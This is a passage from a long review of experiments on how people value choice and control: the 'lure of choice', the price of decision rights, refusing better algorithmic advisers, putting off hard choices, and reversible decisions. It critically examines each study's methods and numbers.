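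These results don't prove that people were attracted by the choice itself. A participant who can't decide between the three clubs and picks one at random will head for the area with two clubs two times out of three. If she compares those two only when she gets there, she will often settle on the better one, so that club gains from having Atom nearby. In the nightclub experiment, 64 percent of people headed for the two clubs in both conditions, and in the bank experiment an average of 68 percent went to the bank with two accounts. Both figures are close to two-thirds. Asking people for their favourite beforehand would help, because someone with a clear favourite has no reason to pick at random.

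### Four doors

Bown and her colleagues also used a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. A prize is behind one of four doors, and a player picks one. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has nothing behind it. The player can then stay with her door or switch to one of the other two closed doors. Her first door still has a 25 percent chance of hiding the prize, so each of the others has a better one:

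(1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

Switching doors is the better decision whether a player must name her new door at once or can first announce that she will switch and then pick between the two. Bown and colleagues found that people switched more often when they could announce the switch first and pick a door afterwards, so in this game the lure of choice led them to the better decision.

They may have misread the odds, though. The two other doors together have a 75 percent chance of hiding the prize, but the player can open only one of them. Someone who sees them as a pair may think that switching gives her the full 75 percent. Siddiqi (2009), in *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, used the four-door problem in an experimental market and found that when individuals had this bias, market prices reflected it too.

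Bown and her colleagues attribute the lure to a rule of thumb that favours choice. They argue that following it usually works in nature, but less well in a world designed by marketers. The rule can't be universal, because people sometimes avoid the branch with more options. Bown describes an experiment by Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood (1999) in which people chose between one restaurant and their pick of three others. Each of the four restaurants was used in turn as the single option. If people simply went to their favourite, the percentages choosing the single option should add up to 100 across the four versions. In seven of nine sets of options, they added up to between 105 and 125, so people chose the single option more often than they would have by simply going to their favourite.

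Brenner and colleagues think comparing options makes their drawbacks more noticeable. If so, people might welcome a second option only when it is easy to reject, as Atom was. The casino results don't fully fit this explanation, because the lure worked better when it was harder to reject because it offered a slightly higher chance of winning a smaller prize.

### Larger samples and other countries

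Chan and Feldman plan to repeat the nightclub, bank, casino and four-door experiments with about 1,000 people online. Their plan passed peer review in February 2024, before they collected any data. Savage (2024) writes in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* that nobody had directly replicated the original experiments. Chan and Feldman will count the replication as successful if at least three of the four scenarios show the original effect. They also added a condition without a lure, which the original experiments lacked.

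In *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice, Mental Accounting, and Overconfidence*, Hoffmann and Anwar (2024) adapted the experiments for 837 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. Participants chose between pizza places, between banks and between doors. They scored 1 for following the lure and 0 for ignoring it, with half a point for switching in both versions of the door game. The average score was 0.52 in Australia, 0.50 in China, and 0.47 in both Germany and the United States.

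These similar scores don't show that the lure works everywhere. A person who flipped a coin for every decision would score 0.5 on average for the pizza places and for the banks. In the door game, she would score 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 another quarter of the time, for an average of 0.375. Her overall score would be

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375) / 3 ≈ 0.46

which is hardly below what people scored. Hoffmann and Anwar found that people who were more accepting of unequal power scored slightly lower, but the whole statistical model explained very little of the variation.

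Countries differ more on how long a menu should be. In a telephone survey by Rozin and colleagues that Bown describes, most respondents in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom preferred an ice cream parlour with 10 flavours to one with 50. The United States was the only country surveyed without a majority for the shorter menu. But someone who prefers 10 flavours to 50 might still prefer two flavours to one.

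### Free choice after learning the rewards

People who make a single hypothetical decision never see what choosing gets them, but Munuera and colleagues had 58 people make the decision repeatedly and see the results. In the first stage of each trial, participants picked one of two coloured squares, one for free choice and the other for forced choice. In the second stage, they saw two abstract pictures. If they had picked free choice, they could select either picture. Otherwise, they had to select the one the computer marked, because the other key did nothing. A green euro sign meant they had earned a reward.

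Players practised free and forced trials equally often, usually for at least 48 trials, before they could decide between the two. The researchers told them that the reward rates would stay the same afterwards, but not what the rates were. By the time the test began, most players had learned which picture was better, and they kept selecting it. They were therefore unlikely to prefer free choice because they needed to learn more about the pictures.

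| Chance of reward: better free picture | Other free picture | Forced picture | Free choice picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 66% |

Ten of the players had slightly different intermediate probabilities, but their average preference was about the same.

When both free pictures pay half the time, a player may think she can spot a pattern in the rewards. Chance will also make one picture look better than the other for a while, and she may judge the free option by that picture. Or she may have an illusion of control, the belief that her actions influence a chance outcome. Each of these could make free choice look more profitable than it is.

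Belief in a pattern, a lucky picture or special skill is a poor explanation for choosing freely when the forced picture always gives a reward. None of these can improve on a certain reward, and a free choice adds only the chance of a mistake. Players did make occasional mistakes, earning a reward on 98.9 percent of free choices, compared with 100 percent of forced ones. They still picked free choice about two-thirds of the time.

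Boredom is harder to rule out as an explanation. Munuera and colleagues point out that players who picked free choice nearly always selected the same picture, so they weren't looking for variety. But finding that picture still gives a player a little more to do than pressing the key the computer has marked. If boredom were the main reason, the preference for free choice should have grown over the trials, but it stayed level when one picture was clearly better.

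A player might also prefer free choice because she suspects that the computer will eventually mark a picture that doesn't pay. That suspicion should fade as the forced picture keeps paying, so a steady preference for free choice counts against this explanation too. But a player who rarely picks forced choice has few chances to learn that the marked picture reliably pays.

The averages also hide a disagreement between players. Munuera and colleagues fitted computer models of learning to each person's choices. For 16 of the 58 players, the best model gave some weight to the worse free picture, even though they seldom or never selected it. In simplified form, the value of the free option in this model is

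value = w × better picture + (1 − w) × worse picture + bonus

Here w is the weight on the better picture, and the bonus is the value the player adds for choosing herself. Take a player with w = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.05. When every picture pays half the time, free choice is worth 0.55 to her and forced choice 0.5, so she chooses. When one free picture always pays and the other never does, free choice is worth 0.95 and forced choice 1, so she lets the computer decide. The 16 cautious players did pick free choice less as the worse picture got worse, while the others picked it more. For 33 of the 41 players who preferred free choice overall, the best-fitting model included the bonus.

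### How many rewards players gave up

Another 36 people took part in Munuera and colleagues' pricing experiment, described earlier, in which the forced picture paid more and more often. They picked free choice on 68 percent of trials when it paid 75 percent of the time, the same as the better free picture, on 49 percent when it paid 85, and on 39 percent when it paid 95. The researchers estimate that the group as a whole was indifferent at 88 percent. The price of a choice was therefore

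0.88 − 0.75 = 0.13

or about 13 rewards in every hundred trials. They weren't confused about the odds. Asked afterwards how often each picture paid, they put the better free picture at 70 to 73 percent and the worse one at 35 on average, when the true figures were 75 and 25.

However, the rewards were pictures of euros. Each participant received 40 euros, 10 of which supposedly depended on performing the trials correctly, and collecting more green signs didn't increase the payment. Munuera and colleagues accept that large enough payments for each success might remove the preference in most people. The experiment shows that players would miss a goal the researchers had set them, which is weaker evidence than if they had given up money.

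The researchers also see a lasting appetite for choice in the fact that 32 of the 36 players sometimes chose freely even when the forced picture paid 95 percent of the time. But a player who matched her responses to the payoffs, as pigeons tend to, would pick free choice on 44 percent of trials without valuing it at all:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.95) ≈ 0.44

The actual figure was 39 percent. The best evidence that people like choosing is therefore the 68 percent at equal payoffs. But the equal-payoff trials always came first, so some of the later drop could reflect fading interest rather than the rising price.

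### Taking away some of the control

The same 36 people had already played a version in which every picture paid 75 percent of the time, so neither the player nor the computer could improve the outcome by picking one picture over the other. In forced trials, the computer marked one of the two pictures at random, so players who wanted variety could get it there without choosing. The players still picked free choice on 69 percent of trials.

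Munuera and colleagues then had the computer sometimes swap the picture a player had selected for the other one, in both free and forced trials. If people choose because they feel in control, swaps should weaken their preference for free choice. That preference fell by 2.4 percentage points when swaps occurred on 15 percent of trials, and by 5.4 points when they occurred on 30 percent. Neither drop is large, and the overall trend could easily be due to chance. But at least 70 percent of selections still worked, which may be enough to sustain a feeling of control.

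Swaps did change how players moved between the two options. When swaps were common, players were less likely to return to free choice after a forced trial. Swaps did not affect how likely they were to choose freely again after a free choice. The researchers interpret the drop after forced trials as a sign that choice is less attractive when control is poor.

After a free choice, players normally tended to stay with a picture that had just paid and leave one that hadn't. After a swap, they tended to select the same picture again regardless of the result. Munuera and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that players were trying to restore their sense of control. But a player who treated a swapped trial as a glitch and ignored its result would behave in the same way, and ignoring it would not reduce her expected winnings, since all the pictures paid equally often.

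### Several buttons, and buttons that do different things

A lift with two buttons for the ground floor gives a passenger two things to press but only one place to go. A free choice can be empty in the same way. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measure how much difference it makes which action a person takes. Instrumental divergence is the degree to which her actions differ in the probabilities of their outcomes. For two actions with outcome probabilities P₁ and P₂, it is

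D = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o) / M(o)]

where o is a possible outcome and M(o) is the average of P₁(o) and P₂(o). An outcome that an action never produces adds nothing to that action's sum.

Suppose one slot machine gives a green token 70 percent of the time and a red one 30 percent of the time, while another gives blue 70 percent of the time and red 30 percent. The average probabilities are 0.35 for green, 0.35 for blue and 0.3 for red. For the first machine, the sum is

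0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.3) = 0.7

The second machine gives the same sum, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. Two green machines would have a divergence of zero, because it makes no difference which one the player uses.

Mistry and Liljeholm had 24 students learn what four machines produced, two green and two blue. The students then repeatedly chose a room with two machines and played there six times. When all the machines paid the same on average, students chose a room with one green and one blue machine significantly more often than a room with two identical machines. The researchers conclude that people may value flexible control for its own sake.

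But the mixed room had a practical advantage. About every fourth block, the researchers changed what the tokens were worth, and they did so after students had committed to a room. In some blocks, a blue token was worth $1, a green one $2 and a red one $3. The average payoffs were then

green machine: 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $3 = $2.30

blue machine: 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $3 = $1.60

A student in a mixed room can play the green machine and earn $2.30 each time. A student in a room with two identical machines earns either $2.30 or $1.60 each time, depending on which kind she has, or an average of $1.95 if both are equally likely. Over six plays after such a change, the mixed room is therefore worth $2.10 more on average. The researchers changed the values to make flexibility matter, and they acknowledge that the preference might weaken or vanish if the values stayed fixed.

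This also weakens their evidence that students gave up money for divergence. They value the mixed room at $1.95 a play, the average of its two machines, so a student who picks it over a room with two green machines would lose 35 cents a play. But she loses nothing if she always plays the green machine. The students clearly favoured the mixed room over two poor machines and had no significant preference when the alternative was two good ones. People who cared only about winnings would do the same. The winnings were also fictional, and the students knew they would not receive them.

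In a second experiment, another 24 students could play for themselves or have a computer alternate between the two machines. They favoured playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when both had identical machines. They also lost their preference for the mixed room if the computer would be playing in it. Mistry and Liljeholm were testing whether students simply liked seeing more colours, and this result counts against that because the computer would have shown them just as many. The students may have wanted control, but playing for themselves also let them move to the better machine when the token values changed, which the computer would not do.

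The students evidently cared whether their choices made a difference. Other results suggest that people and animals may also like having choices that don't affect the outcome. Catania's pigeons preferred two discs that produced the same grain after the same wait, and Munuera's players wanted to choose between pictures that paid equally often. To test whether divergence has any value of its own, an experimenter could fix the token values for the whole session, tell participants so and pay them real money. If participants still preferred the mixed room, the only benefit it could give them would be control over the colour of their tokens.

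## The price people put on deciding for themselves

The players who gave up rewards in order to choose were playing only for pictures of euros. Economists have run similar experiments with real money, often by giving a participant the right to make a decision and letting her hand it to another person or a computer. If she keeps it, she may value deciding for herself, but she may also expect to decide better or distrust whoever would take over. To measure how much money she would give up just to decide for herself, the experimenters have to account for those other reasons.

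### One game and two unlabelled lotteries

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to do this without asking people what they expected. They had 104 people play a game in pairs at the University of Zurich, and ran control sessions with another 68 a year later. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project. The other, the agent, may take it over. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and buys a chance of success, at a cost that rises steeply:

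cost in points = 0.01 × (chance of success in percent)²

In one of the ten games, the principal's preferred version of the project pays her 220 points and the agent 190 if it succeeds. The other version pays her 190 and him 220. If the project fails, each gets 100 points, worth 6 Swiss francs.

Both players choose a version and a chance of success before they know who will be in charge. The principal also names the lowest chance of success she would accept from the agent. If the agent's number is at least that high, he runs the project, and otherwise she does. She can't see his number, so she gains nothing by bluffing. Her best minimum is the one at which she would be equally happy to keep control or hand it over, because a lower one may lose her the project on terms she dislikes and a higher one may leave her with a project she would rather have given away.

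Suppose she would buy a 60 percent chance for herself, which costs 36 points, and also names 60 percent as her minimum for the agent. The table shows what she can earn if she keeps the project, and if the agent just meets her minimum and picks the version he prefers:

| Who runs the project | Her payoff if it succeeds | Her payoff if it fails | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 184 | 64 | 136 |
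| The agent | 190 | 100 | 154 |

By naming 60 percent, the principal rates the two lotteries as equally good, even though the agent's lottery pays her more whether the project succeeds or fails. Being in charge seems to make up for 18 points. But the agent pays the 36 points when he runs the project, so a generous principal might keep control to spare him the cost. Her attitude to risk also matters, because the gap between payoffs differs between the lotteries.

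The experimenters therefore offered her the same lotteries again later, with no reference to the game. Each lottery listed what she and a random other participant could receive, and nobody told her that the numbers came from her own choices. For each one, she named the smallest certain payment she would take instead. A computer then drew a payment at random. If it was at least as much as she had asked for, she received it, and otherwise she played the lottery. Her best strategy was to name her true minimum, because someone who would accept 130 points but asks for 150 misses out if the computer draws 140.

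Generosity and dislike of risk affect her answers both times, but the decision right was at stake only in the game. The difference between her two prices is therefore what the right itself was worth to her:

intrinsic value = price of the agent's lottery − price of her own lottery

If a participant asks 150 points for the agent's lottery and 132 for her own, she valued being in charge at 18 points, or a little over one franc.

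Participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them, by an amount that Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, call economically meaningful. Bartling and colleagues expected this value to grow with the stakes, so they doubled all payoffs and costs in half of the games. They also varied how far the players' interests conflicted. In a different experiment, Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, found that the value depends on the stakes, the risk involved, and whether people face gains or losses.

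On this measure, a sense of fairness can look like a love of control. A selfish player who didn't mind risk would buy 60 percent for herself in this game but accept 40 percent from the agent, because he bears the cost. A principal who thinks the agent should try as hard as she would will name 60 percent, which produces a gap of 18 points even if she has no wish to be in charge. The experimenters showed each principal both lotteries before she confirmed her numbers, so she could see what she was turning down. That should catch careless entries, but a principal with firm views about how hard the agent should try would have no reason to change her numbers.

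### Betting on oneself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) asked people directly what they expected. The 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, were about to take a quiz. The 86 people in three of the four groups looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly. They did the same for questions a partner would answer. They learned only afterwards that they would choose between bets. Each bet paid $20 for a correct answer to one question, either their own or their partner's, and the screen showed the two estimates they had given.

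Participants bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time. The experimenters drew the questions at random, so people with accurate estimates who wanted the most money would have bet on themselves half the time. If the participants had always followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.3 percent of the time. Overconfidence explains about two-thirds of the excess over 50 percent, and a preference for relying on themselves explains the rest.

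The preference was sensitive to price. When the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, participants nearly always followed them. When the estimates were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, although their estimates implied 53.8 percent. Someone who still bets on herself when she thinks she is 10 points less likely to be right gives up

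0.10 × $20 = $2

Owens and colleagues estimated from the point where each person switched to the partner that the average participant would give up between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet, or 8 to 15 percent of what a bet earned on average. They give a range because a few choices don't show exactly where someone would switch. If someone bets on herself when her estimates are equal and on her partner when the partner is 20 points ahead, the higher figure is based on her switching halfway between, at 10 points. The lower figure is based on her paying nothing, because she never bet against her own estimates.

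Under the stricter assumption, 45 of the 69 people who switched consistently would pay nothing to rely on themselves. Another 18 would pay about $3 on average, and six would pay to avoid it. Many of those who would pay nothing still used self-reliance to break ties. Of the 26 who had to choose between equally likely bets, 19 bet on themselves every time.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from a desire for control. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes replaced a bet on the participant's own answer with a lottery, but only if the lottery's odds were at least as good as her estimate. Someone who thinks she has a 60 percent chance, but likes being paid for her own answer, can say 70 and keep the bet on her answer even when the lottery offers 65. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, people facing this kind of procedure report beliefs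 about themselves that are 18 percent too high for the sake of control, and at least 68 percent of what looks like overconfidence is deliberate. If the quiz participants did the same, they put a higher price on control than Owens and colleagues calculated.

The journal version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), also called *The Control Premium*, reports a wider gap. Participants' estimates implied that they should bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. In the earlier version, 64.9 percent was the figure for the fourth group, 22 people who made no estimates and saw the two questions while choosing between the bets. If the wider gap uses that group's choices, it compares them with other people's beliefs, which makes it weaker evidence than the gap of about 3.5 points among people whose beliefs the experimenters knew.

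In both versions, participants gave up less control by betting on the partner than a principal does by delegating. They answered their own quiz questions whichever way they bet, and nobody decided anything for them. They paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, and some may simply have been too proud to bet against themselves.

### Turning down a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), people could hand over an actual decision. The researchers analysed the choices of 50 people in London, who first spent 120 trials picking one of two shapes. Picking the right shape earned £10 on half the trials and avoided losing £10 on the other half. Participants tried to work out what made a shape right, but there was no rule, and everyone was right half the time.

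Participants then saw another 120 pairs, and could leave each choice to a computer program. The screen showed how often the program was right and what it charged. To earn the most money, participants should have delegated on half of the trials, but they delegated on only 29 percent. They kept the choice on nearly half of the trials where delegating would have earned them more, but delegated on only 5 percent of the trials where choosing for themselves would have earned them more. These mistakes cost them about 70 pence a trial on average.

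On trials with gains, the average participant was equally likely to keep the choice or delegate it when the program was worth £8.15 to her. Choosing for herself was worth £5, so the price of control was £3.15. But participants believed they were right 57 percent of the time, and adjusting for this belief lowers the price to £2.50. On trials with losses, the price was £4.18 before the adjustment and £3.53 after it.

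The prices for losses are less reliable. The expected loss ranged from zero, with a perfect program that charged nothing, to £10, with a useless one. Participants' estimated switching points averaged −£0.82 with a standard deviation of £7.23, so some of them must lie outside that range. For those participants, the estimated price is an extrapolation to offers they never saw. The 70 pence figure is safer because it comes from choices people actually made.

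Even that figure depends on how the fee worked, which the article describes in two ways. Participants owed the fee only if the program was right, but a worked example deducts it every time. If the researchers deducted it every time in all their calculations, they undervalued the programs, and participants gave up more by refusing them than the figure suggests.

A single estimate per person also makes overconfidence hard to rule out. Participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone might feel 80 percent sure about one pair and keep that choice, then delegate the next because she has no idea. Her confidence could well average 57 percent overall, but it would be higher on the trials where she kept the choice. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting an estimate for every question.

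Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that participants knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. Participants made the better decision about whether to delegate in about 73 percent of cases. But they could have known that they got roughly a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing which ones, or that nearly all of their mistakes were refusals to delegate.

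### Deciding, being left alone and having power

A principal who keeps a decision gets three things at once. She carries out her own decision, nobody else interferes with her earnings, and she affects someone else's earnings. Ferreira and colleagues call the corresponding motives self-reliance, independence and power. They repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan and changed who would take over the project:

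| Who takes over the project | Motives for keeping it |
|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, independence, power |
| A program, with no other person involved | Self-reliance |
| A program that decides on behalf of another person | Self-reliance, power |

Comparing the two programs shows how much people will pay for power, and comparing the person with the program that acts for someone shows the same for independence. In both countries, principals put a significant price on keeping control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. This fits the finding that the Londoners paid to keep decisions from a program when no other person was involved.

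But self-reliance is also whatever remains after the experimenters account for the other two motives. If principals demand too high a chance of success for some reason unrelated to control, they will probably demand it from a program too, and the experimenters will count the error as self-reliance. Fairness is an unlikely reason, because the programs set the chance of success at random and the principals knew it. A principal might still name 60 percent as her minimum just because she had 60 in mind for herself.

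Other experiments have found different motives. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) found that people pay for independence, not for power or the freedom to choose. Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants named a price for carrying out their own choice before making it, while Ferreira's had already chosen a version and a chance of success. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people who have made a decision mainly want to see it carried out and care less about interference. Meemann's results also suggest that the motive depends on the setting. People who valued decision rights more tended to care more about self-determination and, when they faced losses, about others not interfering.

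None of these experiments found that people pay for power itself. Ferreira and colleagues caution that power may still be attractive outside the laboratory because it brings status and recognition.

People may also want to have contributed to the result. *Don't patronize me!* calls this a preference for authorship and uses it to explain a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). People were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted much better than they did, unless they could influence its prediction slightly. People who want authorship might be satisfied with a small say in the decision and pay little for more, while people who want independence would still object to the part that others decide.

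### When people prefer not to decide

Some people would pay to avoid control. In the quiz experiment, 15 people bet on their partner at least once after estimating that they themselves were more likely to be right, and one did so six times. These bets could be slips, or the people may have doubted estimates they had made in 15 seconds. They may also have preferred to let someone else be responsible for the result.

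Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) found that people valued larger menus less than smaller ones. This contradicts Kreps's assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse, since people can ignore them. People may prefer a smaller menu because comparing many options is tiring, or because they expect to regret the ones they turn down. Large assortments can also make people put off choosing.

This finding is compatible with the price people put on decision rights, because Le Lec and Tarroux varied how many options people had, while Bartling and colleagues varied who chose. A diner who finds forty dishes tiresome may pay for a menu of five and still object if her companion orders for her. Deciding was also easy in the delegation experiments, where a principal picked one of two versions and a number, and the Londoners picked one of two shapes. The same people might have paid less to decide, or even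 paid someone else to do it, if they had needed to read a long contract or compare forty dishes.

The value people put on choosing may also depend on whether the choice can end badly and whether they find out that it did. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020), people completed a simulated sales task or a card task, with or without a choice. Those who could choose were more satisfied with their gains, but no more satisfied with their losses. In the card task, people also preferred to have a choice when selecting between gains. The article's subtitle refers to "trading freedom of choice to minimize financial losses".

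The Londoners, by contrast, chose for themselves just as often when facing losses as when facing gains. But they didn't see the results of their choices while they were deciding whether to delegate. Someone who never finds out that she picked the wrong shape has little to regret. She may be less keen to choose again if the screen tells her she has just lost £10.

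## Putting off decisions and searching for the best

Someone who is afraid of choosing badly can put off the decision instead of handing it to someone else. Waiting is free, but the offer may expire, and she has to do without until she decides. Tversky and Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people put off a decision more often when the options are hard to compare. If they are right, adding a good option to a menu can leave more people with nothing.

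### Two good CD players

In their best-known experiment, which Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) describe in *Reason-based choice*, students imagined that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day clearance sale. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the various models. Three groups saw different offers:

| On offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
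|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Sony, on sale at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa on sale at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

These results are a problem for any theory in which a shopper gives each option a fixed value and picks the one with the highest value. Suppose the Sony is worth 8 to her and waiting is worth 6, so she buys the Sony. If the shop adds an Aiwa worth 9, she buys that instead, and if the Aiwa is worth 5, she still buys the Sony, so no value for the Aiwa can make her wait. Across a group, adding a second player should therefore leave the share who wait the same or reduce it, but adding the good Aiwa raised it from 34 to 46 percent.

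Shafir and colleagues explain the pattern by the reasons people can give themselves for a choice. When the Sony is alone, its low price is reason enough to buy it. The good Aiwa gives people an equally good reason to buy something else, while the bad one makes the Sony look even better. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly recalled going to buy an encyclopedia for his children, finding two attractive ones and going home with neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

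A shopper could also wait because seeing a good player at $169 makes her think that there are other bargains to find, or that she knows less about CD players than she thought. Tversky and Shafir therefore ran a version with real prizes and no chance to wait. They paid 80 students $1.50 to fill in a questionnaire, then let them swap the money for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75 percent swapped. When they could choose either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47 percent swapped.

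In another experiment, people looked through 12 gambles and then chose between two. Some had a hard choice, between a 65 percent chance of $15 and a 30 percent chance of $35. Others had an easy one, between a 65 percent chance of $15 and a 65 percent chance of $14. Either group could pay $1 to add a gamble drawn at random from the 12. In a parallel version with student flats, anyone who kept searching risked losing the flats already found. On average, people asked for another option 64 percent of the time when the choice was hard and 40 percent when it was easy.

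The hard pair contains everything worth having in the easy pair, plus a gamble that pays more on average:

0.30 × $35 = $10.50, against 0.65 × $15 = $9.75

People paid more often to add a random gamble when the pair was hard to choose between, even though the addition was less likely to improve on that pair. Another gamble also wouldn't help them choose between the two they already had.

### Paying $5 to find out an exam result

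Tversky and Shafir also asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the day before they got their results, but for $5 they could keep it open until the day after. Of the students who didn't yet know their result, 32 percent chose to buy the holiday and 61 percent chose to pay the $5. Of those who imagined they had passed, 54 percent chose to buy the holiday, as did 57 percent of those who imagined they had failed.

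Many people seem to have paid for news that could not change their decision, and such news has no option value. But different students answered each version, so the percentages alone could also mean that some people wanted to celebrate and others wanted consolation. The news would affect those people's decisions, so their $5 would be well spent. Tversky and Shafir checked this by asking another 123 students about both results. About a third would have decided differently depending on the result, well short of the 61 percent who chose to pay.

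About 30 percent of the students who already knew their exam result also paid the $5. They may have wanted a day to think, or to ask a friend along. Roughly half of the 61 percent might therefore have paid to wait even if they had known their result.

Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated this experiment as part of a replication with 890 people online and found an effect at least as large as the original.

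### Forty replications

The CD player findings have held up less well. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications with 26,703 people in total, some close copies of the original experiments and others new tests of the same idea. The studies compared two competing options with a single option or with a pair in which one was clearly better, and difficult trade-offs with easy ones. The results cast doubt on whether hard choices reliably make people defer.

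The original evidence was not very strong. The percentages who waited correspond to 57 of 124 students with the good Aiwa and 41 of 121 with the Sony alone, a difference that just misses significance on a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.054). A theory of fixed values still can't explain a rise in waiting if there is one, but it is uncertain how often the rise occurs.

Whether people put off a choice may depend on how well they know their own preferences. Dhar (1997) found that people deferred more when the options were close in attractiveness, but that this mattered much less once they had practised trading the options off against money. Someone who has worked out what an extra feature is worth to her no longer finds it hard to compare two similar products.

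People also put off decisions because they are important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. This did not happen when one option was clearly better. Taking longer over important decisions is generally a good habit because there is usually something to learn in the meantime, but the participants did so even when there was nothing to learn.

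### The right to change one's mind

A shopper can also decide now and keep the right to return what she bought. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, suspected that this has a hidden drawback. People are good at finding virtues in things they have to keep. A buyer who can't return a cramped sports car learns to enjoy how snug it is, but one who can still return it keeps asking herself whether it is too small.

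In one experiment, Harvard students learned to develop photographs. Each student made two prints of pictures that mattered to them and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Those who couldn't swap came to prefer the print they had kept by a wider margin than those who could. The difference remained about a week later, when nobody could swap any more. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected that being able to swap would make no difference.

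The students who could swap may have chosen less carefully in the first place. So in a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert waited until people had chosen before telling them whether their choice was final. People ranked nine art posters and picked either their third or fourth favourite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, those with a final choice ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average, while those who had a month to change their minds ranked it about where they had before.

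These experiments are small. Only 25 students in the photography experiment and 29 in the poster experiment reported how they actually felt about their choice, and the poster result is borderline significant (p = 0.05). The photography analysis also left out the one student who swapped prints, understandably, since she no longer had the print she had first chosen. But the people who change their minds are the ones who benefit from being allowed to, so an experiment that excludes them measures the drawbacks of that right and misses most of its benefits.

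When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to another 89 students, 66 percent said they would rather be in the group that could change its mind. They didn't have to give anything up to state this preference, and the preference may not have been a mistake. Gilbert and Ebert point out that being able to change one's mind is valuable when the consequences of a decision are unclear and a bad choice would be dreadful, as with a job or a marriage. The poster experiment is weak evidence about such decisions because everyone could see both posters before choosing.

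Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster tested whether being able to reverse a decision strains people mentally in *Keeping one's options open* (2011). In one experiment, words related to the decision came to mind more easily while people could still change it. In another, people with a reversible decision had less working memory available and felt more regret, and the loss of working memory statistically accounted for the regret. *Reversible decisions* (2013), a later article, suggests that people who can still change their minds dwell on the faults of what they chose and the merits of what they turned down. It would help to know how long these effects last, since a few minutes of distraction would matter little compared with being able to return a sofa.

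*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, a review by Bullens and van Harreveld, calls the evidence that reversible decisions are less satisfying unequivocal. That seems too strong for a literature that began with two groups of fewer than 30 people, and the reviewers were partly assessing their own work. The idea is plausible, but it needs a large replication like the one done for the CD player study.

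Being able to reverse a choice can lead people to spend more as well as feel less content. In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, people imagined buying a flat and choosing its extras. Those who could change their selection later without penalty chose more extras and spent more.

### Chocolates shown one at a time

Even a final choice can feel unfinished if something better might turn up. In *Eternal Quest for the Best*, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013) had 87 people pick one of five gourmet chocolates to taste. Half saw all five descriptions together. The others saw them one at a time but could still choose any of the five at the end, so both groups had the same information and options. Throughout, participants also had to remember either a two-digit number or a ten-digit one, which left little attention for anything else.

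After tasting their chocolate, participants could enter a draw for a whole box of it or switch to another kind, including one they knew only by name. Among people with an easy number to remember, 75 percent of those who had seen the chocolates together kept their original choice, compared with 26 percent of those who had seen them one at a time. Those who had seen them one at a time were also less satisfied with the taste, rating it 5.4 out of 7 against 6.4. Among people with a ten-digit number to remember, about 70 percent kept their choice whichever way they had seen the chocolates.

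Mogilner and colleagues think that people who see options one at a time imagine a better one still to come, if they have attention to spare. The switches to the unknown chocolate are the best evidence for this, because nobody could have picked it for its description. But the percentages imply that only 7 of 19 people switched to it in one group and 2 of 20 in the other, so the result depends on a few people.

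In a stricter second experiment with 198 people, those who saw the chocolates in sequence had to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. Again they were less likely to keep their choice than people who saw all five together (29 percent against 54). This is easier to explain, since many of them chose before seeing the whole menu and it was sensible to switch afterwards. The results among people who saw all five together are more telling. Those who had first written about a time when they felt hope became less satisfied, and 29 percent of them switched to the unknown chocolate, compared with 2 percent of those who had written about their route from home that morning.

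### People who always want the best

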